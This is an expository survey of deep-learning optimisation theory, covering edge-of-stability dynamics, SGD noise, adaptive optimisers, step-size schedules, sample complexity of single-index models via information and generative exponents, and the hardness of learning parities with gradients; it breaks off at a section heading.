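Gradient descent can bounce even without noise. In a one-dimensional bowl of curvature *S*, a step with step size *η* multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − *ηS*. If *S* is greater than 2/*η*, this factor is below −1, so the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum and gets further away each time. This suggests that training can work only where the largest curvature, known as the sharpness, is below 2/*η*.

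Networks regularly cross this limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 by full gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. The sharpness rose steadily to 200 by around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and the loss went up. But the run didn't diverge. The sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings shrank. Similar cycles followed for the rest of training, while the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Nobody has yet fully explained why the sharpness rises.

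The loss *L*(*x*, *y*) = ½*yx*² shows why the curvature stops rising. The curvature along *x* is *y*, so *y* sets how steep the valley is. If *x* swings between 0.1 and −0.1, the slopes along *x* are opposite and cancel. The slope along *y* is ½*x*², or 0.005, on both sides, so every step lowers *y* and makes the valley wider. In any valley whose steepness varies along its length, swings from side to side push toward the wider part, and larger swings push harder.

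Cohen and colleagues average out the swings and derive an equation, called the central flow, for the smoothed path. The measured loss is the loss on this path plus a contribution from the swings. The first part falls steadily even while the total rises, so it shows progress that isn't visible in the loss curve. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, but the equation gave accurate numerical predictions of the long-term course of training for several kinds of network. The smoothed path differs from the one gradient descent would take with infinitesimal steps, because it includes the push toward lower curvature.

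A single gradient contains no information about how the curvature changes nearby, but the average of gradients from both sides of a valley does. Large steps that swing across the valley therefore give gradient descent more information about the landscape than a single gradient can. That information comes only from the region the steps cross, so it isn't evidence of a distant solution.

Song and colleagues repeated their experiment at the edge of stability and got the same results. The gradient lay almost entirely in the steep directions, steep-only updates failed to lower the loss, and shallow-only updates worked as well as full ones. The swings had the same effect here that batch noise had in the earlier experiment. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) cites other researchers' studies of the same regime in SGD, in Adam and in descent methods that measure step length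 differently.

### Noise as blurring

Noise can also help, by smoothing over small obstacles. Kleinberg and colleagues show this by regrouping the steps of SGD. Each step consists of a full gradient step and a random displacement −*ηω*, where *ω* is the noise in the batch gradient. Let *v* be the weights after the full gradient step but before the displacement. To get from one *v* to the next, we first add the displacement and then take a gradient step from wherever it leads. Averaged over the noise, this gives

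average new *v* = *v* − *η*∇*G*(*v*), where *G*(*v*) = average over *ω* of *L*(*v* − *ηω*).

On average, then, SGD performs gradient descent on *G*, a blurred copy of the loss. For example, the loss ½*x*² + 0.1 cos(20*x*) is a bowl with ripples, which create many local minima within a distance of 2 from the centre. If the noise shifts the weight *x* by a uniformly random amount of up to 0.157 in either direction, the blur averages over exactly one ripple, so the ripples cancel and leave a plain bowl.

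The theorem built on this idea assumes that the blurred loss satisfies *P* ≥ *c* × distance² for some target. The noise has length at most *r*, the original gradient changes at a rate of at most *β*, and the step size is smaller than 1/(2*β*), *c*/*β*² and 1/(2*c*). Kleinberg and colleagues prove that after enough steps, with probability at least ½, the squared distance from *v* to the target is at most

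20*b*/*λ*, where *b* = *η*²*r*²(1 + *ηβ*)² and *λ* = 2*ηc* − *η*²*β*².

The weights then stay in a somewhat larger region, whose squared radius grows only with the logarithm of the number of further steps. When *η* is small, *b*/*λ* is about *ηr*²/(2*c*), so smaller steps let the run settle closer to the target. But they also blur the loss less, so the ripples may return. This trade-off favours starting with large steps and reducing them in stages, as long as the landscape is better behaved close to the target.

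Kleinberg and colleagues illustrated this on a spiky one-dimensional function, with 100 random starts at each noise level. Without noise, the runs got stuck in many different minima. With moderate noise, they all reached the area around the solution, mostly within 1.5 of it, and restarting from there with less noise brought them closer. With too much noise, the runs became something like random walks.

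The theorem guarantees much less than the experiment shows. In the rippled bowl above, *β* is 41 and *c* is 1, so the step size must be below about 0.0006. Even with the best permitted step size, the theorem guarantees only that the weights get within about 29 of the centre, although the ripples can trap them only within 2 of it. The theorem also assumes that the blurred slope points toward the target. Blurring can uncover a long-range trend hidden by small bumps, but it can't create one.

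### Methods that rescale the gradient

If we knew the curvatures, we could correct the direction with Newton's method. At (1, 10) in the first bowl, dividing each entry of the gradient (100, 10) by its curvature gives (1, 10), and moving in the opposite direction leads straight to the minimum. The method is impractical for large networks because the Hessian of a model with a million weights has 10¹² entries, so practitioners use less demanding kinds of rescaling (preconditioning).

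Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient entry, so at (1, 10) Adam moves in the direction (−1, −1). The cosine between the step and the direction to the minimum is then 0.77, up from 0.198 for plain gradient descent. But this improvement depends on the bowl's axes lining up with the weights. If we rotate the bowl by 45 degrees, so that its steepest direction is (1, 1), the gradient at the corresponding point is about (78, 64). Adam again moves along (−1, −1), which is now the steepest direction, and the cosine falls to 0.10, about half that of plain gradient descent.

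Muon, a more recent optimiser, rescales the update to a whole weight matrix at once. It breaks a running average of the matrix's gradient into independent patterns, each pairing one combination of inputs with one combination of outputs, and gives them all about the same strength. If two patterns have strengths of 100 and 10, both become about 1. Rotating the layer's inputs or outputs doesn't change these strengths, because the patterns rotate too. Equal strength is only a guess at the best rescaling, which depends on the curvature along each pattern, and Muon doesn't measure that.

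Song and colleagues measured what rescaling does in practice by computing the effective step size separately for the steep and shallow parts of the gradient. These are averages over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training for their transformer:

| Method | Steep directions | Shallow directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
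| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

Momentum has this effect because successive gradients along a steep direction tend to have opposite signs and cancel, while those along a shallow direction add up. With the momentum setting of 0.9 used here, a constant gradient would eventually produce steps ten times the normal size, close to the measured factor of 8. Training was generally faster in experiments with larger effective steps in the shallow directions.

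None of this shows that the updates point more directly at the final weights. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found lower cosines for Adam on CIFAR-10, but they measured the raw gradient at each point on Adam's path, not Adam's own update, so their result doesn't show that the updates point less directly either. Neither group reports a direct test, which would compare the rescaled update with the direction to an endpoint from another run.

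Rescaling also changes where training goes. Cohen and colleagues analysed RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, at the edge of stability. They found that its oscillations adjust the step sizes to the local curvature and also steer the weights toward regions of lower curvature, where larger steps are possible. Part of an adaptive method's speed may therefore come from reaching these regions, without its steps pointing any more accurately toward the optimum.

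### The best step size and the schedules people use

In terms of *P*, the earlier formula for the best step size is *P*/*g*², where *g* is the length of the gradient. A step size more than twice that increases the distance to the optimum. In a one-dimensional bowl of curvature *S*, twice the best step size is 2/*S*, which is also the limit at the edge of stability.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues computed this locally best step size throughout training, using the final weights as the target. On ImageNet it rose for the first few epochs and then fell, much like the linear warm-up and cosine decay commonly used there. On WikiText-2 it fell roughly linearly, which is another common schedule. They suggest that the geometry of the loss could help design better schedules.

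The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. With plain SGD, the self-term contributes *ηg*² to *P*, and dividing by *g*² leaves exactly *η*, the step size in use. In a random walk the other contributions nearly cancel, so the "best" step size is the one the experimenters used, and a run with a warm-up and a cosine decline would produce a curve of the same shape. Only departures from the schedule are informative. On ImageNet, the locally best step size fell more sharply after the warm-up than the usual schedule does, which the random walk doesn't explain.

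A steady drift would raise the locally best step size above the random walk's value. In the earlier model with a drift of *δ* per step and *r* steps left, it is about *η*(1 + *rδ*²). It falls in a straight line when *η* is constant, as on WikiText-2, although those runs used Adam and the formula assumes plain SGD. For the CIFAR-10 run, with *δ* = 0.0085 and 37,240 steps, it would start at 3.7 times the step size in use and fall to that step size by the end.

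Noise provides a better reason to reduce the step size. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, most of the noise in high dimension is perpendicular to the direction of the target. It adds to the length of the step without helping it get anywhere. If the noise has a typical length *n*, the largest step size that still reduces the expected squared distance is

2*P* / (*g*² + *n*²).

Close to the target, *P* becomes small while *n* often does not, so the step size has to shrink. Far from the target, a larger step is safe, and in the river picture it is also faster. Wen and colleagues used this reasoning to modify the warmup-stable-decay schedule. To extend a run, they raised the step size again from the decayed model, because the decay also moves the weights downstream. Developers normally go back to the model from before the decay. For language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, the modified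 schedule gave lower validation loss than the original for the same compute, and it roughly matched separate runs with a cosine schedule tuned for each compute budget.

Warm-up needs a different explanation, since the weights are furthest from their destination at the start. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, attribute it to curvature. They propose that the sharpness is at most

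*H*₀ + *H*₁ × (loss − lowest possible loss),

with *H*₀ and *H*₁ constant. If *H*₀ is 10 and *H*₁ is 9, an excess loss of 10 allows a sharpness of 100, which limits the step size to about 0.02. Once the excess loss has fallen to 1, the bound is 19 and the limit is about 0.1. A step size that follows the bound therefore grows as training gets going. Alimisis and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges faster with such a schedule than with any fixed step size on losses of this kind, and that several simple networks satisfy the condition if their weights are suitably constrained. The early gradients needn't point the wrong way for warm-up to help.

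Consider the two-weight network with loss (*uv* − 1)². If *u* and *v* start equal and close to zero, the strongest curvature is about 2 at first. It falls to 1 by the time *uv* reaches ½, when the loss has dropped from about 1 to 0.25, and then rises to 4 at the solution. The bound explains why the step size can increase at first, but it doesn't predict the later rise in curvature that leads to the edge of stability.

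In transformers with 70 to 410 million weights, Alimisis and colleagues found that estimated sharpness fell roughly in line with the loss early in training. They estimated sharpness by dividing the difference between gradients from consecutive batches by the length of the step. Because their steps were so small, differences between the batches may account for much of the estimate. They also trained a 70-million-weight model with larger step sizes and two kinds of starting weights. Sharpness always switched from falling to rising at the same loss, after about 20% of the total reduction in loss. A warm-up schedule based on the bound, with one setting to tune, matched a tuned linear warm-up on language and vision models and did better than no warm-up.

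## How much does the first gradient reveal about a hidden target?

Nobody knows where the best weights of a real network are, so testing whether the first gradient points toward them requires a stand-in. Theorists avoid this problem by using a model in which the optimum is a hidden direction they choose, so they can calculate how strongly the first gradient points toward it.

Each input *x* in this model is a list of *N* independent standard normal random numbers. The label is *f*(*z*), where *z* = *w*\* · *x* is a single number and *w*\* is a hidden direction of length 1. For example, *x* could contain 10,000 measurements of a patient, and the label could be a risk that depends on one weighted sum of them. The network is a single neuron that computes *f*(*w* · *x*). To predict the labels, SGD has to turn *w* toward *w*\*.

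In *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) worked out how many examples this takes with online SGD, which takes one step on each example and never reuses it. They rescale *w* to length 1 after each step, so only its direction matters.

The overlap *m* = *w* · *w*\* is the cosine between the current weights and the hidden direction. At a random start its typical size is 1/√*N*, or 0.01 for *N* = 10,000. Weak recovery means reaching an overlap, such as 0.1 or 0.5, that doesn't shrink as *N* grows. Training before weak recovery is called the search phase, and the rest is the descent phase.

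### The pull toward the target

The numbers *w* · *x* and *z* are both standard normal, and their correlation is *m*. The average squared loss therefore depends on the weights only through the overlap. These are the results for three simple functions, scaled so that the average of *f*² is 1:

| *f*(*z*) | Average loss | Pull toward *w*\* |
|---|---|---|
| *z* | 2 − 2*m* | 2 |
| (*z*² − 1)/√2 | 2 − 2*m*² | 4*m* |
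| (*z*³ − 3*z*)/√6 | 2 − 2*m*³ | 6*m*² |

The pull is the rate at which the loss falls as the overlap grows. The three functions are the first Hermite polynomials after the constant, and almost any *f* is a weighted sum of such polynomials. If *cⱼ* is the weight of the *j*-th one, Ben Arous and colleagues show that the average loss is

2 Σ *cⱼ*² (1 − *mʲ*),

plus a constant for any noise in the labels. When *m* is small, the lowest power of *m* dominates. This power, *k*, is the information exponent, and the pull is about 2*kcₖ*² × *m*^(*k*−1).

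A small change to *f* can change its information exponent *k*. For example, *z*³ has *k* = 1, because it equals (*z*³ − 3*z*) + 3*z* and so contains a multiple of *z*. Subtracting 3*z* raises *k* to 3.

With *N* = 10,000 and an initial overlap of 0.01, the pull is of order 1 for *k* = 1, 0.01 for *k* = 2 and 0.0001 for *k* = 3. But SGD uses the gradient on one example, not the average gradient. This gradient is a multiple of *x*, whose length is about √*N* = 100, so its noise has size about 100. Nearly all of this noise is perpendicular to *w*\*, and only about 1 unit lies along it.

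If the initial overlap is positive, the average first step along the sphere of unit-length weights follows the shortest route to *w*\*. Its alignment cosine is about 0.71, short of 1 only because the straight line to *w*\* cuts through the sphere. But when *k* is 2 or more, the average gradient is tiny compared with the noise.

When *k* is 2 or more, the pull also vanishes at zero overlap, so the gradient can only amplify whatever overlap the random start has. For *k* = 2, the gradient pulls a start with an overlap of −0.01 toward −*w*\*. This does no harm if *f* is even, because −*w*\* then gives the same labels. For *k* = 3, the pull is always toward *w*\*, but a start at −0.01 moves toward zero overlap, where the pull disappears. Ben Arous and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the initial overlap is positive, as it is in half of random starts.

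### From the pull to the number of examples

To estimate how many examples SGD needs, we can average the gradient over *n* of them. This leaves the pull unchanged but shrinks the noise to about 100/√*n*. The average gradient's cosine with *w*\* is then about the pull times √*n*/100, as long as that is well below 1. If this cosine is much smaller than the overlap *w* already has, a step mostly adds noise and dilutes the overlap. The cosine equals the overlap when *n* is about 1/pull², which is *N*^(*k*−1).

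For *k* = 3 this takes 100 million examples. After that, the pull grows with the square of the overlap, so the rest is quick. For *k* = 2 it takes only 10,000 examples, but each batch of that size multiplies the overlap by a roughly constant factor, so the number of batches needed grows like log *N*. For *k* = 1 one example is enough, but the pull doesn't strengthen as the overlap grows, and SGD still needs about *N* examples to build a substantial overlap.

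Ben Arous and colleagues prove that these rates are correct up to logarithmic factors:

| *k* | Familiar cases | Examples needed | For *N* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU and sigmoid neurons, linear and logistic regression | *N* | 10 thousand |
| 2 | Phase retrieval, online principal component analysis | *N* log *N* | about 90 thousand |
| 3 | *z*³ − 3*z*, third-order tensor PCA | *N*² | 100 million |

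For larger *k*, the number is *N*^(*k*−1). Phase retrieval recovers a signal from measurements that lose its sign, such as *z*² or |*z*|. Tensor PCA finds a hidden direction in noisy arrays of numbers, which have three dimensions when *k* = 3. The exponent *k* can also depend on the data. If the inputs come from two clusters centred on opposite points, finding the direction that separates them has *k* = 1 when one cluster is larger and *k* = 2 when they are equal in size.

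The proof that SGD fails with fewer than *N*^(*k*−1) examples is weaker for *k* ≥ 3 because it assumes very small steps. For *k* = 3 and *N* = 10,000, the step size, which multiplies the gradient, can be at most about one millionth. If the step size can be up to about 1/*N*, the proof rules out success only below *N*^(*k*/2) examples, or 1 million here.

### Why the search uses up the data

Suppose that *k* = 3, and ignore the noise. While the overlap *m* is small, it grows at a rate proportional to *m*², so going from *a* to *b* takes a time proportional to 1/*a* − 1/*b*. Growing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 98 units of time. The overlap reaches 0.02 after 50 units and 0.1 after 90. But the loss depends on *m*³, so when the overlap reaches 0.1, the loss has fallen by only 0.1% of the total possible drop. A loss curve would look flat for more than nine tenths of the time it takes to reach 0.5.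 At the same step size, going from 0.5 to 0.9 would take only about 2 more units.

For *k* = 2 the imbalance is smaller. At *N* = 10,000, the same calculation gives about 4 units for the search and 1.3 for the climb from 0.5 to 0.9, so the search takes about three quarters of the run. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that for every *k* ≥ 2, the share of examples used in the descent phase shrinks to zero as *N* grows, though only like 1/log *N* when *k* = 2.

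In their simulations with *N* = 3,000, runs from random starts used 300,000 examples for *f* = *z*² and 90 million for *f* = *z*³ − 3*z*, almost all of them during the search. These runs also took quite different paths through the search. Runs that started with an overlap of 0.5 learned both functions within 1.5 million examples and stayed close to the path that noiseless gradients would give.

So far the neuron has computed the same function *f* as the target, which is unrealistic. If it computes a different function *g*, the pull depends on the products of the Hermite weights of *f* and *g*. With one choice of Hermite weights, the overlap rises to 0.71 and stops there. If the leading product has the wrong sign, the gradient pushes the neuron's weights away from *w*\*. If the labels are *z*² − 1 and the neuron is linear, the average loss is the same in every direction, so the weights wander.

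### Ordinary networks and ordinary steps

Rescaling the weights and taking tiny steps simplifies the analysis, but people don't train networks this way. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) removes both restrictions and proves that ordinary one-example SGD needs at least about *N*^(*k*−1) examples when *k* ≥ 2, and about *N* when *k* = 1, before the loss drops noticeably. The result holds for step sizes up to about 1/√*N*. For *k* = 3 and *N* = 10,000, that is 0.01, about ten thousand times the limit in the earlier proof.

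Barzilai and Shamir analyze the search phase as a random walk. Each step adds a multiple of the latest input to a neuron's weights. If those multiples were constants, the weights would be a sum of random inputs, and their overlap with *w*\* would stay near 1/√*N* however far the weights moved. In real SGD, the multiples depend on the inputs and on earlier steps. They prove that the walk still behaves in much the same way, provided that the average gradient is weak and that rare, very large gradients don't dominate.

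The result covers two-layer networks whose width is any fixed power of *N*. It also covers deeper networks if they are much narrower than *N* and their gradients stay well behaved, which the proof doesn't guarantee. The target can depend on several hidden directions. For example, if the label is a product of three smooth, bounded functions with mean zero, each applied to a different perpendicular direction, *k* is 3. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and the correlation loss, which is minus the product of the network's output and the label.

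A hidden target can be hard to find even when the information exponent *k* is 1. Barzilai and Shamir point out that a rapidly oscillating *f* can have a first Hermite weight that is nonzero but so small that the pull toward the target is negligible.

### Larger batches

The threshold of *N*^(*k*−1) applies to one way of training, and other ways of using the same data can do better or worse. The simplest change is a larger batch. *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) shows that increasing the batch size up to *N*^(*k*/2) reduces the number of steps but not the total number of examples. For *k* = 3 and *N* = 10,000, batches of 1 million examples reduce the search from 100 million steps to about 100.

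With squared loss, batches larger than this waste data because they don't save any more steps. The gradient of the squared loss contains a term that depends only on the network's own output, and in very large batches this term's negative feedback dominates. The correlation loss omits the term, so with it, batches approaching 100 million examples can reduce the search to a number of steps that grows only like a power of log *N*.

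Finding the target in a single step takes about *N*ᵏ examples, or a trillion for *k* = 3, because averaging has to reduce the gradient's noise below the pull toward the target. Many smaller steps need only 100 million because each gain in overlap strengthens the gradients that follow.

### Transforming the labels

The gradient of the squared loss on one example is

2 × (output − *y*) × (gradient of the output).

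In the gradient, the label *y* appears only multiplied by a function of the input and the weights, so averaging the gradient over many examples measures correlations between the label and functions of the input. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) explains that efficient methods restricted to such correlations need about *N*^(*k*/2) examples. SGD can achieve this rate on a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over nearby weights. For *k* = 3 and *N* = 10,000, smoothing reduces the requirement from 100 million examples to 1 million.

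Methods that use the labels in other ways can do much better. For example, *y* = *z*³ − 3*z* has *k* = 3. Its correlation with *z* is zero because *y* falls as *z* rises between −1 and 1, which cancels the steep rise outside that range. But labels above 2 occur only when *z* is above 2, and labels below −2 only when *z* is below −2, so the extreme labels reveal the sign of *z*. Cubing the labels gives these extremes more weight. The average of *y*³ × *z* is 324, so the transformed problem has an information exponent of 1.

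Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent, *k*\*, as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. In an extreme case, the label is *z* multiplied by independent random noise with mean zero. The average label is then zero whatever the value of *z*, so correlations between the labels and functions of the input contain no information about *w*\*. Squaring the labels reduces the information exponent from infinity to 2.

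Damian and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can succeed with about *N*^(*k*\*/2) examples, or about *N* if that is larger, where *k*\* is the target's generative exponent. They also prove that two broad classes of efficient methods need this many, though the proof for one class relies on an unproven conjecture. An exhaustive search over directions would need only about *N* examples, but far too much computation. As *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes, the generative exponent of a polynomial is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise, so about *N* examples are enough for any polynomial. But Damian and colleagues construct smooth functions with arbitrarily large generative exponents. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the idea to targets with several hidden directions.

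Plain SGD misses this shortcut because the best transformed label can be uncorrelated with the original. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) proves this for targets with high information exponents.

### Using the same data twice

Training can transform the labels without anyone changing the loss. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, give a short derivation. Suppose a neuron with activation function *σ* starts with zero weights and takes a step on the example (*x*, *y*). With the correlation loss, the step moves the weights to *ησ*′(0)*yx*. If the neuron then processes the same example again, its input is *ησ*′(0)‖*x*‖²*y*, which depends on the label. The second gradient step is therefore

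*η* × *y* × *σ*′(*ησ*′(0)‖*x*‖²*y*) × *x*.

The label now passes through the nonlinear function *σ*′, so the gradient contains powers of *y*. This wouldn't happen on a new example, because the weights wouldn't yet depend on its label.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, prove that two steps on one batch can be enough for weak recovery, with a number of examples proportional to *N*. In simulations with *N* = 5,000 and batches of 15,000, a neuron gained a clear overlap with the target direction of *z*³ − 3*z* after two steps on the same batch, but learned nothing when each step used a fresh batch. Neither method worked for even functions, and the proof shows that no fixed number of steps on batches of this size would help. This is because an even function gives *z* and −*z* the same label, so no transformation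 of the label can reveal the sign of *z*.

Lee and colleagues prove that SGD with reused batches can learn any polynomial of one hidden direction to a small error from about *N* examples times a power of log *N*. Other functions need about *N*^(*k*\*−1) examples, or *N* if that is larger. The theorem assumes suitable activation functions and that the two layers are trained separately. In a simulation closer to normal practice, a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons that reused examples learned *z*³ − 3*z* from a number of them roughly proportional to *N*. One-pass SGD failed to reach even weak recovery with a number proportional to *N*².

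Reusing examples can also help when *f* is an even function, if training lasts long enough. In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied *f* = *z*², for which one-pass SGD needs about *N* log *N* examples. They first prove that full-batch training with the correlation loss and rescaled weights also fails when the number of examples is much smaller than *N* log *N*. The path of the weights depends on the sum of *yxx*ᵀ over the examples, and the weights end up along the leading eigenvector of this matrix.

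A single large label can determine that direction. With *N* = 10,000 and 50,000 examples, the largest *z*² is typically about 18. In the scaling that Kovačević and colleagues use, the true direction contributes a strength of about 6, but this one example contributes 2 × 18 × 10,000/50,000, or about 7, so the weights turn toward the example instead. Capping *z*² at 8 in both the labels and the network, as in their simulations, limits each example's contribution to about 3. They prove that with a high enough cap, a number of examples proportional to *N* is enough. With squared loss and very small starting weights, gradient descent then finds the exact direction after a search phase whose length is proportional to log *N*.

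### Larger steps, and other ways around the limit

Reusing data helps only if the steps are large enough. In Lee and colleagues' formula, *σ*′ is nearly constant when *η*‖*x*‖² is tiny, so the second gradient step is almost the same as the first. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, prove that the number of examples needed falls from about *N*^(*k*−1) to about *N*^(*k*\*−1) as the learning rate of the first step on each batch increases. (Both numbers have a minimum of about *N*.)

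They also found a way to transform the labels without a second pass, by updating the output layer first, with a large step, and then the hidden layer. The first update makes the output weight depend on *y*, and the hidden layer's gradient multiplies this weight by *y*, which produces *y*². If the information exponent of *f*² is 1 or 2, as it is for *z*³ − 3*z*, the number of examples needed is almost proportional to *N*.

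This table summarises the rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Those factors can be large, so the last column is useful only for comparison.

| Method | Examples needed (at least *N*) | For *z*³ − 3*z* and *N* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One huge step | *N*ᵏ | 1 trillion |
| One-pass SGD | *N*^(*k*−1) | 100 million |
| SGD on a smoothed loss | *N*^(*k*/2) | 1 million |
| Reused batches with large steps | *N*^(*k*\*−1) | 10 thousand |
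| Alternating layers with large steps | *N*, if *f*² has exponent 1 or 2 | 10 thousand |

Two other results also change the limit. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) shows that Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent, can recover the hidden direction with weight averaging. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that when the learner gathers its data interactively instead of receiving independent random inputs, the information exponent no longer predicts how well SGD does.

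*Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) points out that the original exponent still matters for plain one-pass SGD with squared or cross-entropy loss. Developers often train large language models in close to a single pass, but the thresholds don't transfer directly to these models because text is not a list of independent random numbers. Any structure in the inputs that favours the relevant directions could give the search a better start.

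### Is some initial alignment necessary?

In the hidden-direction model, SGD amplifies a small overlap that exists by chance. In *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed for gradient descent to learn*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network always needs this kind of initial overlap. For each neuron, they average the product of its output and the target over all inputs, square the result, and average that square over random initializations. They define the initial alignment as the largest of these values among the network's neurons.

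Their theorem concerns targets that turn *n* bits into one bit, with all inputs equally likely. Initial alignment counts as negligible if it shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/*n*. Noisy gradient descent here adds random noise to every entry of the gradient and caps large entries. If the initial alignment is negligible for a randomly initialised neuron with a suitable activation function, such as ReLU, then noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network can't do noticeably better than guessing on a padded version of the target. The padding consists of extra input bits that don't affect the answer. The result holds for any network size and number of steps that grow like a fixed power of *n*.

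If the alignment is negligible, the target must depend mostly on combinations of many bits at once. The proof then uses the symmetry of the random starting weights, which don't favour any input bit over another. Because of this symmetry, a network that can learn the target can also learn it with the input bits in any other order. After padding, these reorderings give a great many versions of the target that are almost uncorrelated with one another. The gradient is then nearly the same whichever version is the true one, and the added noise hides the small differences, so the informational property fails.

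The theorem rules out much less than its title suggests, because its negative result does not apply if there is even a very faint alignment. In the hidden-direction model, the squared correlation between a random neuron and the target is of order 1/*N*ᵏ, which is about 10⁻¹² for *k* = 3 and *N* = 10,000. An analogous theorem would not count this as negligible, because for any fixed *k* it is still a fixed power of 1/*N*. One-pass SGD can find such a target, though it may need an impractical number of examples.

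The proof also doesn't cover convolutional networks or real-valued inputs, although Abbe and colleagues expect similar results for some of these cases. Nor does it show that the original target is hard to learn without the padding. For example, it doesn't apply to the parity of all the input bits, because reordering the bits doesn't change that function. Polynomial activation functions are a genuine exception, because a network with such an activation can have zero initial alignment with a simple product of a few inputs and still learn it.

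Another limitation is that the theorem assumes noise added independently to each gradient entry, and the random differences between real batches don't behave that way. Barzilai and Shamir describe problems on which proofs based on artificial or worst-case noise are too pessimistic about SGD. In Abbe and colleagues' own experiments, which included convolutional networks, lower initial alignment generally went with lower accuracy after training. This supports using initial alignment as a rough guide to difficulty, even for networks the theorem doesn't cover.

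## When does the gradient reveal almost nothing about the target?

The first gradient contains a signal about a hidden direction that shrinks as a fixed power of the dimension. For other targets the signal shrinks exponentially, and the standard example is parity. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones in a chosen subset of the input bits is odd or even. If we write each bit as 1 or −1, the parity is the product of the chosen bits. The learner gets random inputs with correct labels and must work out which bits matter.

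Accuracy can't show a learner that it is getting closer to a parity target, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs and so have zero correlation. Suppose the label is the parity of 15 of 30 bits, and a learner has found 14 of them and predicts their parity. The missing bit flips the answer on half of all inputs, so the learner is right exactly half the time, the same as a coin toss.

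Other methods can solve the problem easily. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits matter, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than 30 random examples are usually enough to determine a 30-bit parity, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, then finds the subset almost instantly. The data contain plenty of information about the target, but it is hard to extract through gradients.

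### The variance bound

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved how little of this information an average gradient can contain. Take a collection of |*H*| candidate targets that are mutually uncorrelated and whose squares average at most 1. At any fixed weights *w*, the variance of the gradient across the candidates satisfies

Var ≤ *G*(*w*)² / |*H*|.

Here *G*(*w*)² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. It depends on the network and the inputs, but not on the target. The loss can be the squared loss or a common classification loss with labels of 1 and −1.

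The proof is short. For the squared loss ½(*p* − *h*)², where *p* is the network's output and *h* the correct label, the gradient is

average of *p* × *g* − average of *h* × *g*,

where *g* is the gradient of the output on one input. The first average is the same for every candidate. In the second, the entry for a single weight *j* is the correlation between *h* and the function *gⱼ*. We can treat functions as arrows in a space with one dimension per possible input. Uncorrelated candidates are then perpendicular arrows, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared correlations of *gⱼ* with all of them add up to no more than the average of *gⱼ*². One function can't correlate strongly with many perpendicular ones. The average squared correlation is therefore at most that amount divided by |*H*|, and adding up over the weights gives the bound.

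With *d* input bits there are 2ᵈ parities, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has a length of at most 2^(−*d*/2) × *G*:

| Input bits | Possible parities | Typical signal, as a fraction of *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.001 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.00003 |
| 48 | about 280 trillion | 0.00000006 |

The last row is the limit of single-precision arithmetic, which stores about 24 binary digits. Rounding can erase a signal of relative size 2⁻²⁴ when a computer adds it to a number of size *G*.

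Batch noise becomes a problem much earlier. Averaging over *n* examples leaves noise of about *G*/√*n*, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes about 2ᵈ examples. For 30 bits, that is about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10*d* ReLU units on randomly chosen parities. A layer of this width can represent any parity of *d* bits, but accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as *d* grew. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable time.

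Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, showed the same failure on a fixed training set. Each input was an image of a 13 × 13 grid whose squares were black with probability ½, and its label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than chance on 1,000 new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed little more than 169 examples.

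The bound holds for every architecture, but it applies to one setting of the weights at a time. To extend it to whole training runs, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that each gradient has a small error, which can be far smaller than machine precision. Under this assumption, learning takes exponentially many steps. They also report an earlier result by Shamir that extends the problem beyond bits. If the label is a periodic function, such as a cosine, of a weighted sum of smoothly distributed inputs, the variance is exponentially small in both the dimension and the length of the weight vector.

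### Flat ground without traps

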